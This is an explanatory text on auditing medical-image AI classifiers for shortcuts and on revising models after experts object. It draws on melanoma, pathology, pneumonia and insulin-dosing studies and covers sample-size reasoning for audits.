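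At this stage the observations are only hypotheses about the model. If the radiologists notice traces at the edge of the image, cropping the edge will show whether the model uses them. To decide whether it should, the developer checks whether images with traces come mostly from sicker patients, and the radiologists judge whether the traces could have any medical meaning.

### Five melanoma classifiers

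The audit by DeGrave and colleagues followed most of this procedure. It covered the two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and a smaller copy of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition. The researchers trained two image generators for each classifier, one on ordinary clinical photographs and one on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, so any distortion the generator added to all its images would appear in both.

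The researchers kept an original only if its altered versions worked for all five classifiers and neither dermatologist rejected them for visual defects. This left 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two dermatologists reviewed the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version it had called malignant. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs they used their own words, which the team merged into a list of standard terms. After that, the dermatologists could pick from the list or add to it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so one dermatologist would need about 24 hours for all 960.

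A dermatologist would also consider many of the differences. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and usually appeared in the malignant version. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Malignant versions also tended to have more colours and, for some classifiers, an irregular pigment network or a blue-white veil.

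The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' predictions, in ways that are harder to defend. Hair usually moved them towards "benign" in dermoscopic images but could move them towards "malignant" in clinical photographs. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggests that such a link could come from chance features of the melanoma images in a training set. Pinker skin moved some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave says the pinkness could come from lighting or colour balance, which would make it a shortcut.

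The researchers tested the pinkness hypothesis by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the audit's best-supported finding because the test did not depend on the generator. Most of the other findings assume that the generator changed only what mattered to the classifier, because the team could not reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without altering something else.

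A second hypothesis, concerning skin tone, fared worse. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently went with the malignant version. The researchers first suggested that this might explain why such classifiers do worse on dark skin, but acknowledged that the images could not separate skin tone from lighting. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) revises this account and reports further tests that changed the images' brightness. The conclusions varied considerably with the method, so the cause remains unknown. Either explanation, skin tone or lighting, would justify testing the classifiers on more patients with dark skin.

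Brown spots on the surrounding skin do not appear in established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they may be medically useful because they can indicate sun damage. DeGrave cites later research in which sun damage around a lesion helped people diagnose a precancerous skin condition and was more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. That could justify treating the spots as a warning, but some of the five classifiers treated them as a sign that the lesion was benign.

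The audit also explained individual errors. ModelDerm had classed one melanoma as benign, but would have called the same lesion malignant if the image had shown lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. Dermatologists would not normally take lighter pigment as a sign of melanoma. Across the audit, the two dermatologists generally agreed on which features differed and in which direction, but not on how often, so the frequencies are too rough for ranking features by their influence.

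### Google's panel

These counterfactuals often changed several features together, and an obvious change can hide a subtle one. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) used StylEx, an image generator with thousands of internal controls, many of which alter a single visible feature. The researchers turned each control up and down on 1,000 images and kept the controls that often changed the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15, about ten per classifier. They did this for eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the front of the eye. Doctors already use these kinds of images for some of the tasks, like detecting cataracts, but not for others, like estimating blood sugar.

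The panel included engineers and social scientists, with an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a chest radiologist for the X-rays. For each feature, the panel saw five animated images and how the prediction changed. The clinicians first described what was changing, and the social scientists added their interpretations. Everyone then reviewed the notes independently and searched the literature before the group met.

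| Visible change | Prediction it raised | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | Known sign |
| Wider retinal veins | Smoker | Known association |
| Enlarged left side of the heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Probably reflects the patient's sex |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormal chest X-ray | Possibly reflects portable machines |
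| Paler eyelid margin | Poorly controlled blood sugar | Possible new sign |
| More visible vessels behind the retina | Male sex | Possible new sign or a quirk of the dataset |

The known signs served as a check that the method could find something real. The eyeliner was a shortcut, which the researchers could investigate because they had trained the same classifier to predict sex as well. Adding eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and women tend to have lower haemoglobin than men.

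Another case shows why auditors need to check the data. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, so the medical experts expected a thicker ring to raise the predicted blood sugar, but it lowered the prediction. Colleagues who knew the dataset pointed out that the images came from an eye-screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Plots of the data supported that explanation.

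The other case involved a classifier that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays. A higher collarbone, typical of X-rays taken in bed, made the classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite because Black patients in the United States are more often hospitalised. But in this dataset, 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were the type usually taken in bed, compared with 75.9% of White patients'. That difference fits the classifier's behaviour, though Lang and colleagues say a full explanation needs more work.

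The pale eyelid is the most interesting medical lead. The panel suggested that it might reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, but make-up, medication and irritants could also explain it. The classifier was also weak. Given one patient with poorly controlled blood sugar and one without, it ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), a later summary of the work, presents such findings as hypotheses for further research. StylEx can show that a paler eyelid changes the prediction, but finding out whether diabetes makes eyelids paler would require a study of patients.

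This study was less strict as an audit than the melanoma study. The panel saw the predictions, and the researchers did not report a measure of agreement. One expert in each field also chose which features the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. That makes sense in a search for new medical signs, but it could remove the shortcuts that an auditor wants to find. For some features, the experts could see that the image was changing but could not describe or explain the change.

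### Pathologists with a checklist

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, published in June 2026, describes a tool called MoPaDi that alters small sections of microscope slides. The main test used a model that predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. Three pathologists reviewed 52 sequences, each running from an original image to a version altered towards the opposite prediction. They also reviewed 32 sequences for two types of lung cancer and, with a trainee, 30 for normal and cancerous bowel tissue.

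The pathologists ticked the features they saw at each end of a sequence. As the images moved towards instability, glands disappeared, tumour cells formed solid sheets and mucus increased, changes that doctors already associate with the condition. In some lung sequences, the altered image kept features of the original cancer type, which suggests that the model relied more on other features.

The checklist allowed kappa to be calculated for each feature, but it could not reveal features it did not list. The summary charts also count a feature as present if at least one pathologist ticked it. If three pathologists each independently ticked an absent feature 10% of the time, the charts would count it as present 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

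The researchers noticed that many altered images also changed colour, perhaps because hospitals stain their slides differently. To separate the effects of tissue structure and staining, they made hybrid images that combined the structure of one version with the staining of the other, then used Shapley values to divide the change in the model's score between the two. When they altered images towards instability, the median change in the score was 8.9. The median contribution was 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from staining, so staining had some influence, but much less than structure. The separation is approximate because the method for transferring stains is imperfect.

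In another test, three pathologists and a trainee looked at 300 images, half of them synthetic, and mistook 41.7% of the synthetic ones for real. Realistic images are easier for pathologists to interpret, but realism is not evidence that the alterations reflect how the model works.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The dermatologists reported pink skin without being asked to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether other kinds of explanation allow such discoveries. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in training images of hands, knees and dogs. They classed a model as faulty only if adding the feature to images from other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class linked to that feature.

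Heatmaps generally highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the tester knew about it. They were much less useful for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag is only a reason to test whether the model uses it as a shortcut.

The researchers concluded that the heatmaps gave no reliable warning when the images did not contain the planted feature. Some of their figures are slightly more favourable. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced different heatmaps for the faulty and clean models, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the study's own scale. But an auditor has no clean model for comparison and could not tell from the difference what was wrong.

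In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The median ratings for the faulty classifiers were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

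The explanations made participants more cautious, but a rating of 3 fell short of rejecting the faulty classifier. Participants rejected it only when they had concept scores and knew about the possible shortcuts. These scores measure how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction, so someone has to think of the concept first. The experiment is only indirect evidence about clinical audits because the participants were not doctors judging medical images.

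*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare types of explanation on this task. Counterfactuals have a particular advantage. If a model relies on a tag, a good counterfactual generator should add one when it alters an untagged image towards the class linked to the tag, so the auditor needs neither a tagged image nor a prior suspicion. Counterfactuals can also show changes that have no specific location, such as a shift in colour.

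Testing each hypothesis on new images, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted features, then deals with the false alarms.

Neither step helps if the generator never produces the relevant change. DeGrave suspects that the melanoma generators were unlikely to alter the size of a lesion, and says that the audit reveals little about rare features such as sutures. An audit of real models also can't show how many faults the experts missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. To estimate this, the organisers could plant a shortcut in a copy of the model, include images from that copy without telling the experts, and count how often the experts report the shortcut.

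### How many cases are enough

That count is one of the figures auditors need to decide on the size of the sample. Suppose a fault shows in a share p of cases, and a reviewer who sees such a case recognises the fault with probability s. Each case then reveals the fault with probability ps. If the cases are independent, the probability that none of n cases reveals it is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so

probability of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

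If a fault appears in 1% of cases, a reviewer who always recognises it needs to examine 299 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it. A reviewer who recognises it half the time needs 598. Two such reviewers examining the same cases would together recognise it 75% of the time and need 398, if their misses are independent. If they both miss it in the same cases, they still need 598.

The formula also shows why auditors should take extra cases from small groups. Suppose a fault affects half of the patients in a group that makes up 2% of the population, and nobody else. The fault appears in 1% of all cases, so a perfect reviewer needs 299 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but only five cases from the group.

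If the review finds no fault, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on how common the fault could be. With a perfect reviewer, a fault with share p goes unseen in n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Finding no fault in 300 cases therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%. If the reviewer recognises the fault with probability s, the bound becomes 3/(ns), so a reviewer who recognises it only half the time doubles the bound to 2%. The 95% confidence level describes the method, meaning that if the true share were above the bound, a review of that size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no fault.

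The rule assumes that the auditors drew the cases at random from the patients on whom doctors will use the model, and that neither the model nor the patients change afterwards. The cases must also be independent, so five photographs of one mole do not count as five cases. Most importantly, the reviewer must be able to recognise the fault, because if s is zero, no number of cases will help. Even when all of this holds, the bound shrinks slowly as cases are added, which is a serious problem in aviation, where failure rates must be very low.

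None of the expert reviews above used a simple random sample of future patients, but the formula still gives a rough idea of how common an unseen fault could be. If the reviewer were perfect and a fault never appeared in 100 dermoscopic images, the upper bound on its frequency would be about 3%. The 52 bowel-cancer sequences came from only 26 patients, so the bound is about 11%. DeGrave also criticises developers of COVID-19 detectors who published only one to three heatmaps. The exact equation gives a bound of 63% for three heatmaps.

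In *DVM-SLC*, a study from August 2026, Çetinel, Gül and Öztaş Kara built a classifier for 11 skin-lesion diagnoses. One of the three researchers, a dermatologist with 15 years' experience, reviewed only one representative case of each diagnosis, with one heatmap for the clinical photograph and another for the dermoscopic image. She checked whether the heatmaps covered the lesion and highlighted medically meaningful features. Unlike the pathologists, she had no second reader, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured.

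A review like this can expose a fault that affects most cases, such as a model that nearly always relies on the ruler. It can't show that the model generally uses sound features. Even if the cases had been random and the reviewer perfect, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 24% across all 11 cases and 95% for any single diagnosis. Çetinel and colleagues describe the review as qualitative, not as a measurement. Their accuracy figures exposed a more serious problem, because in cross-validation the model did not correctly identify any lesions in two of the 11 categories, "other benign" and "other malignant".

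## Changing the model after experts object

After an audit, the developer must decide what to change in response to the objections, which can be hard even when everyone agrees that something is wrong. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project, says doctors would have used the predictions to treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another program, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

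The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the project, gives their explanation. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This early and intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records accurately but was a dangerous guide to admission, because sending these patients home would take away the care that had kept them alive. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method, over a neural network, which could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

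### The revision cycle

Developers may need several rounds of revision, since one change can expose or create another fault. A workable round has six steps:

1. Show the experts explanations for a set of cases chosen in advance.
2. Record every objection in the same form: the feature, the direction and size of its effect, the patients concerned, what the expert expected instead and the medical reason.
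3. Confirm that the model behaves as the explanation suggests, then change one thing.
4. Compare the old and new versions on held-out data, meaning patients whom nobody used for training or editing. Report the results separately for the patients whom the change affects.
5. Show the experts the new explanations mixed with old ones, without labels, so that they can't simply favour the newer version.
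6. Stop according to a rule written before the first round.

The rule might be to stop revising when a round produces no new objection that survives step 3, and to abandon the model if its accuracy for any group of patients falls by more than a set amount. Without a rule, revision tends to end when the experts like the explanations, which can happen even if the model is as bad as before. The developer should also keep one set of patients back until the end, because picking the best version in every round by its results on the same held-out patients gradually fits the model to them too.

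Step 3 can change the training data, the model or only the explanation. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes a tool for changing the data. Health professionals study a dashboard that explains a diabetes model, then remove predictors they consider misleading or set limits that exclude implausible values. The tool retrains the model and shows the new explanations and the change in accuracy. In three studies with 174 health professionals, those with more experience were more confident and effective at making such changes by hand.

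Removing a predictor doesn't always remove its influence. If the pneumonia records also listed inhaler prescriptions, a model retrained without the asthma column could learn from the prescriptions that the same patients were at low risk. Developers can instead change the model directly, by editing what it has learned or training it further with a penalty.

Changing only the explanation does not change the model's predictions. This is the right remedy if the explanation has failed a faithfulness test, but if the explanation was accurate, changing it hides the model's fault from the next reviewer.

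### Editing the pneumonia model

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that people can edit by hand. It is a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and adding 0.7 to them roughly doubles the odds of death. Each f is a curve, and changing one does not affect the others. The researchers' editing tool, GAM Changer, displays a curve and lets the user flatten part of it, smooth it or make it rise steadily. The tool logs every edit, lets the user record the reason for it, and can undo it.

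This model used 46 features from the records of 14,199 patients. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They set the effect of asthma to zero, so it no longer lowered the predicted risk. They replaced a sudden rise in risk around age 86 with a straight line from 81 to 87, because patients just below the jump might miss care they needed. Predicted risk for patients over 100 had dropped to that of people 30 years younger, so they raised it to the level of slightly younger patients.

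Whether these edits improve the model depends on what the score is for. A hospital forecasting deaths needs to know the risk under the care that patients actually receive, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

| Edit | For forecasting deaths under current care | For deciding who needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma effect set to zero | Worse, because these patients really do die less often | Safer than before, but their risk without treatment may be above average |
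| Rise between 81 and 87 smoothed | Better if the jump is due to chance, worse if care changes at that age | Reasonable unless the disease itself changes abruptly |
| Risk after 100 levelled | Better if a few odd records caused the drop, worse if people this old are unusually hardy | Cautious, since nobody has shown that they need less care |

The jump in the age curve needs investigating before anyone smooths it. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses the same type of model to study treatment thresholds, partly because such models can detect abrupt changes that smoother models miss. If doctors start or stop a treatment at a certain age, smoothing the curve would remove the evidence of that practice.

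GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit. Levelling the risk after age 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which means two more wrong predictions among the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. Both were among the 28 patients whose scores changed, a group that was disproportionately female. But the 5,000 were a random sample of the training data, so the edit was not tested on held-out patients.

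Even a proper held-out sample could mislead the editors about asthma. Asthma patients from the same hospitals would have received the same extra care, so the correction would look like an error. Testing on this sample could show how much the edit harms the forecast, but not whether it improves admission decisions. Researchers would need outcomes for asthma patients who did not get the extra care, or a method that accounts for treatment, to find that out.

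Black-box models learn such patterns too. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports that two less readable methods, XGBoost and random forests, also predicted a lower risk after 100 from the same data. All three methods were about equally accurate, but the drop was harder to find in XGBoost and random forests.

In another example from 2022, a physician edited a model that predicted whether doctors would treat a child for sepsis. Since the label recorded what doctors did, a low score could mean that they had waited. The physician flattened a dip in predicted risk at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, where doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked. Among other odd patterns, the physician kept a plateau in risk for children who were breathing moderately fast, because asthma and bronchiolitis often cause fast breathing without sepsis. The physician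 also kept a rise in risk at very high blood pressure, although it probably came from data errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues point out that the preference would be reversed in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

Engineers edit curves in the same way. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) edits a model of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. It adjusts the curves for features whose physics is well understood, without retraining the whole model.

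### Penalising the wrong reasons

An image network has no curves to edit. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change such networks through training. An expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the training program penalises the network for responding to them. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which here has three terms:

loss = −Σ log pₙ + λ₁ ΣΣ (Aₙⱼ gₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

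The first term rewards right answers. For each training image n, pₙ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22.

The second term encourages right reasons by penalizing gradients on pixels the expert marked as irrelevant. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert marked pixel j of image n and 0 otherwise, so unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty. The gradient gₙⱼ measures how fast the sum of the log-probabilities of all possible labels changes as pixel j changes. In most of the experiments λ₁ was 1,000, so a gradient of 0.01 on one marked pixel added 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1. The third term is a routine penalty on large weights θᵢ and doesn't depend on the expert's marks.

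Ross and colleagues chose to penalise irrelevant features because rewarding relevant ones is harder. A network that makes a prediction with high confidence may have a small gradient even on relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. They use a penalty instead of deleting the marked pixels because the experts' marks may be imprecise.

Developers normally choose settings such as λ₁, the strength of the penalty, by accuracy on a validation set, but if the validation images contain the same shortcut, this favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger λ₁ made the network ignore the labels and guess.

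The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary digits. In a simpler task, marking just 50 examples made the network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included marked examples.

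When no expert has marked anything, the program can train one network, then train another with a penalty for relying on the features the first used most. Repeating this produces several networks that are often similarly accurate but rely on different features, and experts can choose among them. With the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary images, although no one had marked the squares.

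A low penalty doesn't prove that the network has stopped using a feature, because the gradient can be close to zero even if removing the whole feature would change the answer. The developer still needs to remove or add the feature and check whether the predictions change.

### Reveal to Revise

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, build this kind of penalty into a full cycle, which they tested on skin lesions and X-rays of children's hands:

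1. **Reveal.** Software groups images with similar explanations, or groups parts of the network that do similar work, and a person inspects the unusual groups. In a model that estimated bone age, this revealed a reliance on the letter L placed beside the hand. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand.
2. **Locate.** The software compares images with and without the mark, learns which pattern of activity inside the network distinguishes them, and uses it to outline the mark. This saves experts from drawing the outlines.
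3. **Revise.** The developer trains the last layers of the network a little longer, with a penalty for using the mark.
4. **Re-evaluate.** The developer copies the mark onto other test images and measures the accuracy, along with the share of the heatmap that falls on the mark.

The researchers went through the cycle three times with one skin-lesion network, correcting for pen marks, then sticking plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn a shortcut.

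| Measure | Mark | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heatmap on the mark | Pen | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| | Plaster | 45.5% | 15.7% |
| | Ruler | 24.2% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy with the mark added | Pen | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| | Plaster | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| | Ruler | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on the original images | None added | 80.1% | 79.9% |

The heatmaps improved far more than the predictions. After three rounds, adding a mark still lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, though the mark may cause part of this loss by covering some of the lesion. A different correction, applied to another network, raised accuracy on images with planted text from 30.2% to 79.4%. The share of the heatmap on the text stayed at around 65%, so anyone comparing the two corrections by heatmaps alone would have preferred the wrong one.

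A follow-up paper, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), keeps the four steps and applies them to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Its main addition makes the second step more accurate. Starting from a few examples of a mark, the software ranks all the other images by how strongly they produce the same activity in the network. A person checks the highest-ranked images, and the software learns again from the corrected labels. This process found rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed.

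The researchers also tested a penalty on the network's response to that internal pattern instead of to marked pixels. It can correct for a change in brightness, which nobody could outline on an image. They planted a shortcut in each image dataset and compared a standard network, ResNet50, before and after the correction:

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without it, before and after | Accuracy with it, before and after |
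|---|---|---|
| Black circle around skin lesions | 87%, 86% | 28%, 76% |
| Timestamp on images of the digestive tract | 97%, 97% | 62%, 96% |
| Brighter chest X-rays | 81%, 82% | 44%, 79% |

These gains are much larger than those in the 2023 experiment, but the planted shortcuts had also done far more damage. The same penalty barely helped vision transformers, a newer type of network, whose accuracy on the brightened X-rays rose from 25% to 31%.

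Another correction needs no further training. It subtracts the network's internal pattern for the mark whenever the network makes a prediction. In one skin-lesion network, this reduced accuracy on unmarked images from 85% to 42%. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage, which happens when the pattern overlaps with features the network needs. Subtracting the pattern only under certain conditions, such as when the image seemed to contain the mark, kept accuracy at 84%.

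The electrocardiogram experiment shows why developers should report results separately for the affected diagnosis. The researchers had planted static in half of the training recordings labelled as showing thickened heart muscle. When they added static to all the test recordings, overall accuracy was still 94%, but the network falsely diagnosed thickened muscle in 43% of the recordings without that condition. The penalty on the internal pattern reduced that rate to 9%.

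### The insulin study

These corrections all changed the model's predictions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study by Haowei He and colleagues, describes a revision cycle that changed only the explanations. A neural network recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and its recommendations differed from the reference doses by about one unit on average. Another program explained each dose by attributing parts of it to single features and to pairs of features. In the earlier fever and low-oxygen example, this method would give 10 points to fever, 20 to low oxygen and 20 to their combination, which an ordinary Shapley value does not show separately.

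To calculate the shares, the program makes many copies of a patient's record, replaces some of the entries in each one and runs the dosing model on all of them. It then fits a regression that predicts the model's doses from the entries left in place. The coefficients of this regression are the explanation. The researchers added medical constraints, so that the program minimised

Σ wₘ × misfit(α·xₘ, yₘ) + Σ λₖ × Constraintₖ(α)

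Here α stands for the coefficients, xₘ records which entries remain in copy m, yₘ is the dosing model's output for that copy, and wₘ is the copy's weight. Each constraint adds a penalty when the coefficients conflict with a medical rule, and λₖ sets the strength of that penalty.

Three board-certified specialists reviewed the explanations, using a standard questionnaire about the features and the direction and size of their effects. Engineers turned their objections into five types of constraint, and the cycle continued until the specialists agreed that the explanations fitted medical common sense. One constraint was for a patient whose insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the previous day, while blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason to give less insulin, whereas a doctor would see it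 as a reason to give more. With the constraint, it counted as a reason to give more.

Three endocrinologists then compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. For each case, they picked the three features they thought should matter most. The share of their picks that appeared among the explanation's top ten features rose from 58.6% for the original explanations to 80.6% for the final ones. The share of items with the right feature, direction and size of effect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

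The revision did not change the dosing model. In the formula, the model's outputs yₘ are fixed and only α can change, so it would have recommended the same dose for every patient before and after. The higher scores show that the explanations moved closer to the doctors' views, which was the purpose of the constraints, but they are not evidence that the model's reasoning improved. If the original explanation of the lunchtime dose was accurate, the model had a dangerous fault and the constraint hid it.

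He and colleagues also tested the explanations with eight clinicians, four of them junior. Each clinician chose doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The stages were at least a week apart. The error is the average difference from doses chosen by three specialists.

| Measure | Unaided | With dose advice | With advice and explanation |
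|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The overall improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but neither step was significant by itself. Only the step from 1.01 to 0.89 measures the effect of the explanations, so the study does not show that they made the doses more accurate. The order was also the same for everyone, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases again. Junior clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Senior clinicians became more confident, although their doses hardly improved.

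In the test with deliberately faulty explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The test covered only ten cases. Its benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline may reflect clinicians losing confidence, which is reasonable when an explanation makes no sense. The test also did not cover the greatest risk created by the constraints, that an explanation will look medically sound but misdescribe the model.

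### Whether the constrained explanations are faithful

He and colleagues reply in effect that the constraints only narrow the choice to explanations that doctors find acceptable. This is a reasonable defence if several explanations fit the model about equally well. With 50 features, their method has 50² + 50, or 2,550, coefficients to estimate. If the program made only 1,000 altered copies of a record, many different sets of coefficients could fit the outputs equally well. Regression methods normally favour sets with few non-zero coefficients, and favouring sets that make medical sense is no more arbitrary.

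However, the shares the program estimates have exact values for each patient, and enough copies would reveal them. Researchers can measure whether the constraints moved the explanation away from those values. They would make new copies of each record that neither version of the explanation had used, run the dosing model on them and compare how accurately each version predicted the doses. Similar errors would support the defence. If the constrained version had larger errors, the explanation would have gained the doctors' agreement by becoming less faithful to the model.

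An average over many copies could still hide a reversed effect, so the researchers should test those effects directly. For the lunchtime dose, they could start by running the model four times. Suppose it recommends 5 units when the record shows neither the lower dose nor the higher glucose, 4 with only the lower dose, 7 with only the higher glucose, and 5 with both. Adding the separate effects, minus 1 and plus 2, to the initial 5 units would give 6, so the combination lowers the recommendation by 1 unit. An explanation that counted the combination as a reason for more insulin would then be wrong about the model, even if it looked sensible to a doctor. The researchers would repeat the runs with other entries replaced, because the method averages over these replacements.

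The study's main text does not report such a comparison. It does report that scrambling individual features in the dosing model confirmed the importance of previous insulin doses, as the explanations suggested. This is some evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, but it does not test the direction of the effects that the constraints reversed.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

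An expert's objection can be mistaken. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers trained an interpretable model to find overshooting tops, the parts of a storm cloud that rise above the rest, in satellite images. They noticed an odd spike in the curve for dark areas and thought the model was using shadows. Closer examination showed that the spike had a different cause. Pahde and colleagues likewise warn that unusual behaviour in a medical network may be clinically valid but rarely needed.

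Experts can also agree that a pattern makes sense but disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with slightly more. Five thought this made sense, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five changed it anyway, one to keep the relationship simple and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not edit it without asking a finance expert. The recorded reason for an edit matters because a preference about fairness needs a different justification from a claim that the model is inaccurate.

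If the objection is about accuracy, the developer can test it by asking the expert to predict where the model will fail. A radiologist who thinks the model detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes should expect it to miss patients who do not have a tube yet, and to raise false alarms for patients who still have one after the lung has recovered. The developer then compares the original and edited models on such patients, preferably at a hospital that treats collapsed lungs differently. If the original does worse, the radiologist was right, but if it does at least as well on enough patients, the radiologist was probably wrong.

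The correct answers in this test have to come from a source other than the expert's opinion, such as a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's recovery. The insulin study could not have shown that the model was right and the specialists wrong, because its reference doses came from specialists. When the objection concerns treatment, as with asthma, even recorded outcomes may not show whether the expert or the model is right, because they depend on the care that patients received.

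Objections are also hard to test in small groups. If the true risk of death in a group is 10%, a sample of 28 patients will include no more than one death about a fifth of the time, making the risk appear to be below 4%. The 28 patients over 100 were too few to show whether the model or the physician was right. When a test is inconclusive, the developer should use the version whose likely errors would do less harm, keep the other version and record the objection as unresolved.

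## Measuring whether explanations improve clinical decisions

Measuring whether explanations improve clinical decisions requires an experiment that tests clinicians under three conditions: working alone, with the model's prediction, and with the same prediction plus its explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows the prediction's benefit, and comparing the last two shows how much the explanation adds. A developer can audit a model, correct it and test its explanations without learning whether those explanations help clinicians make better decisions.

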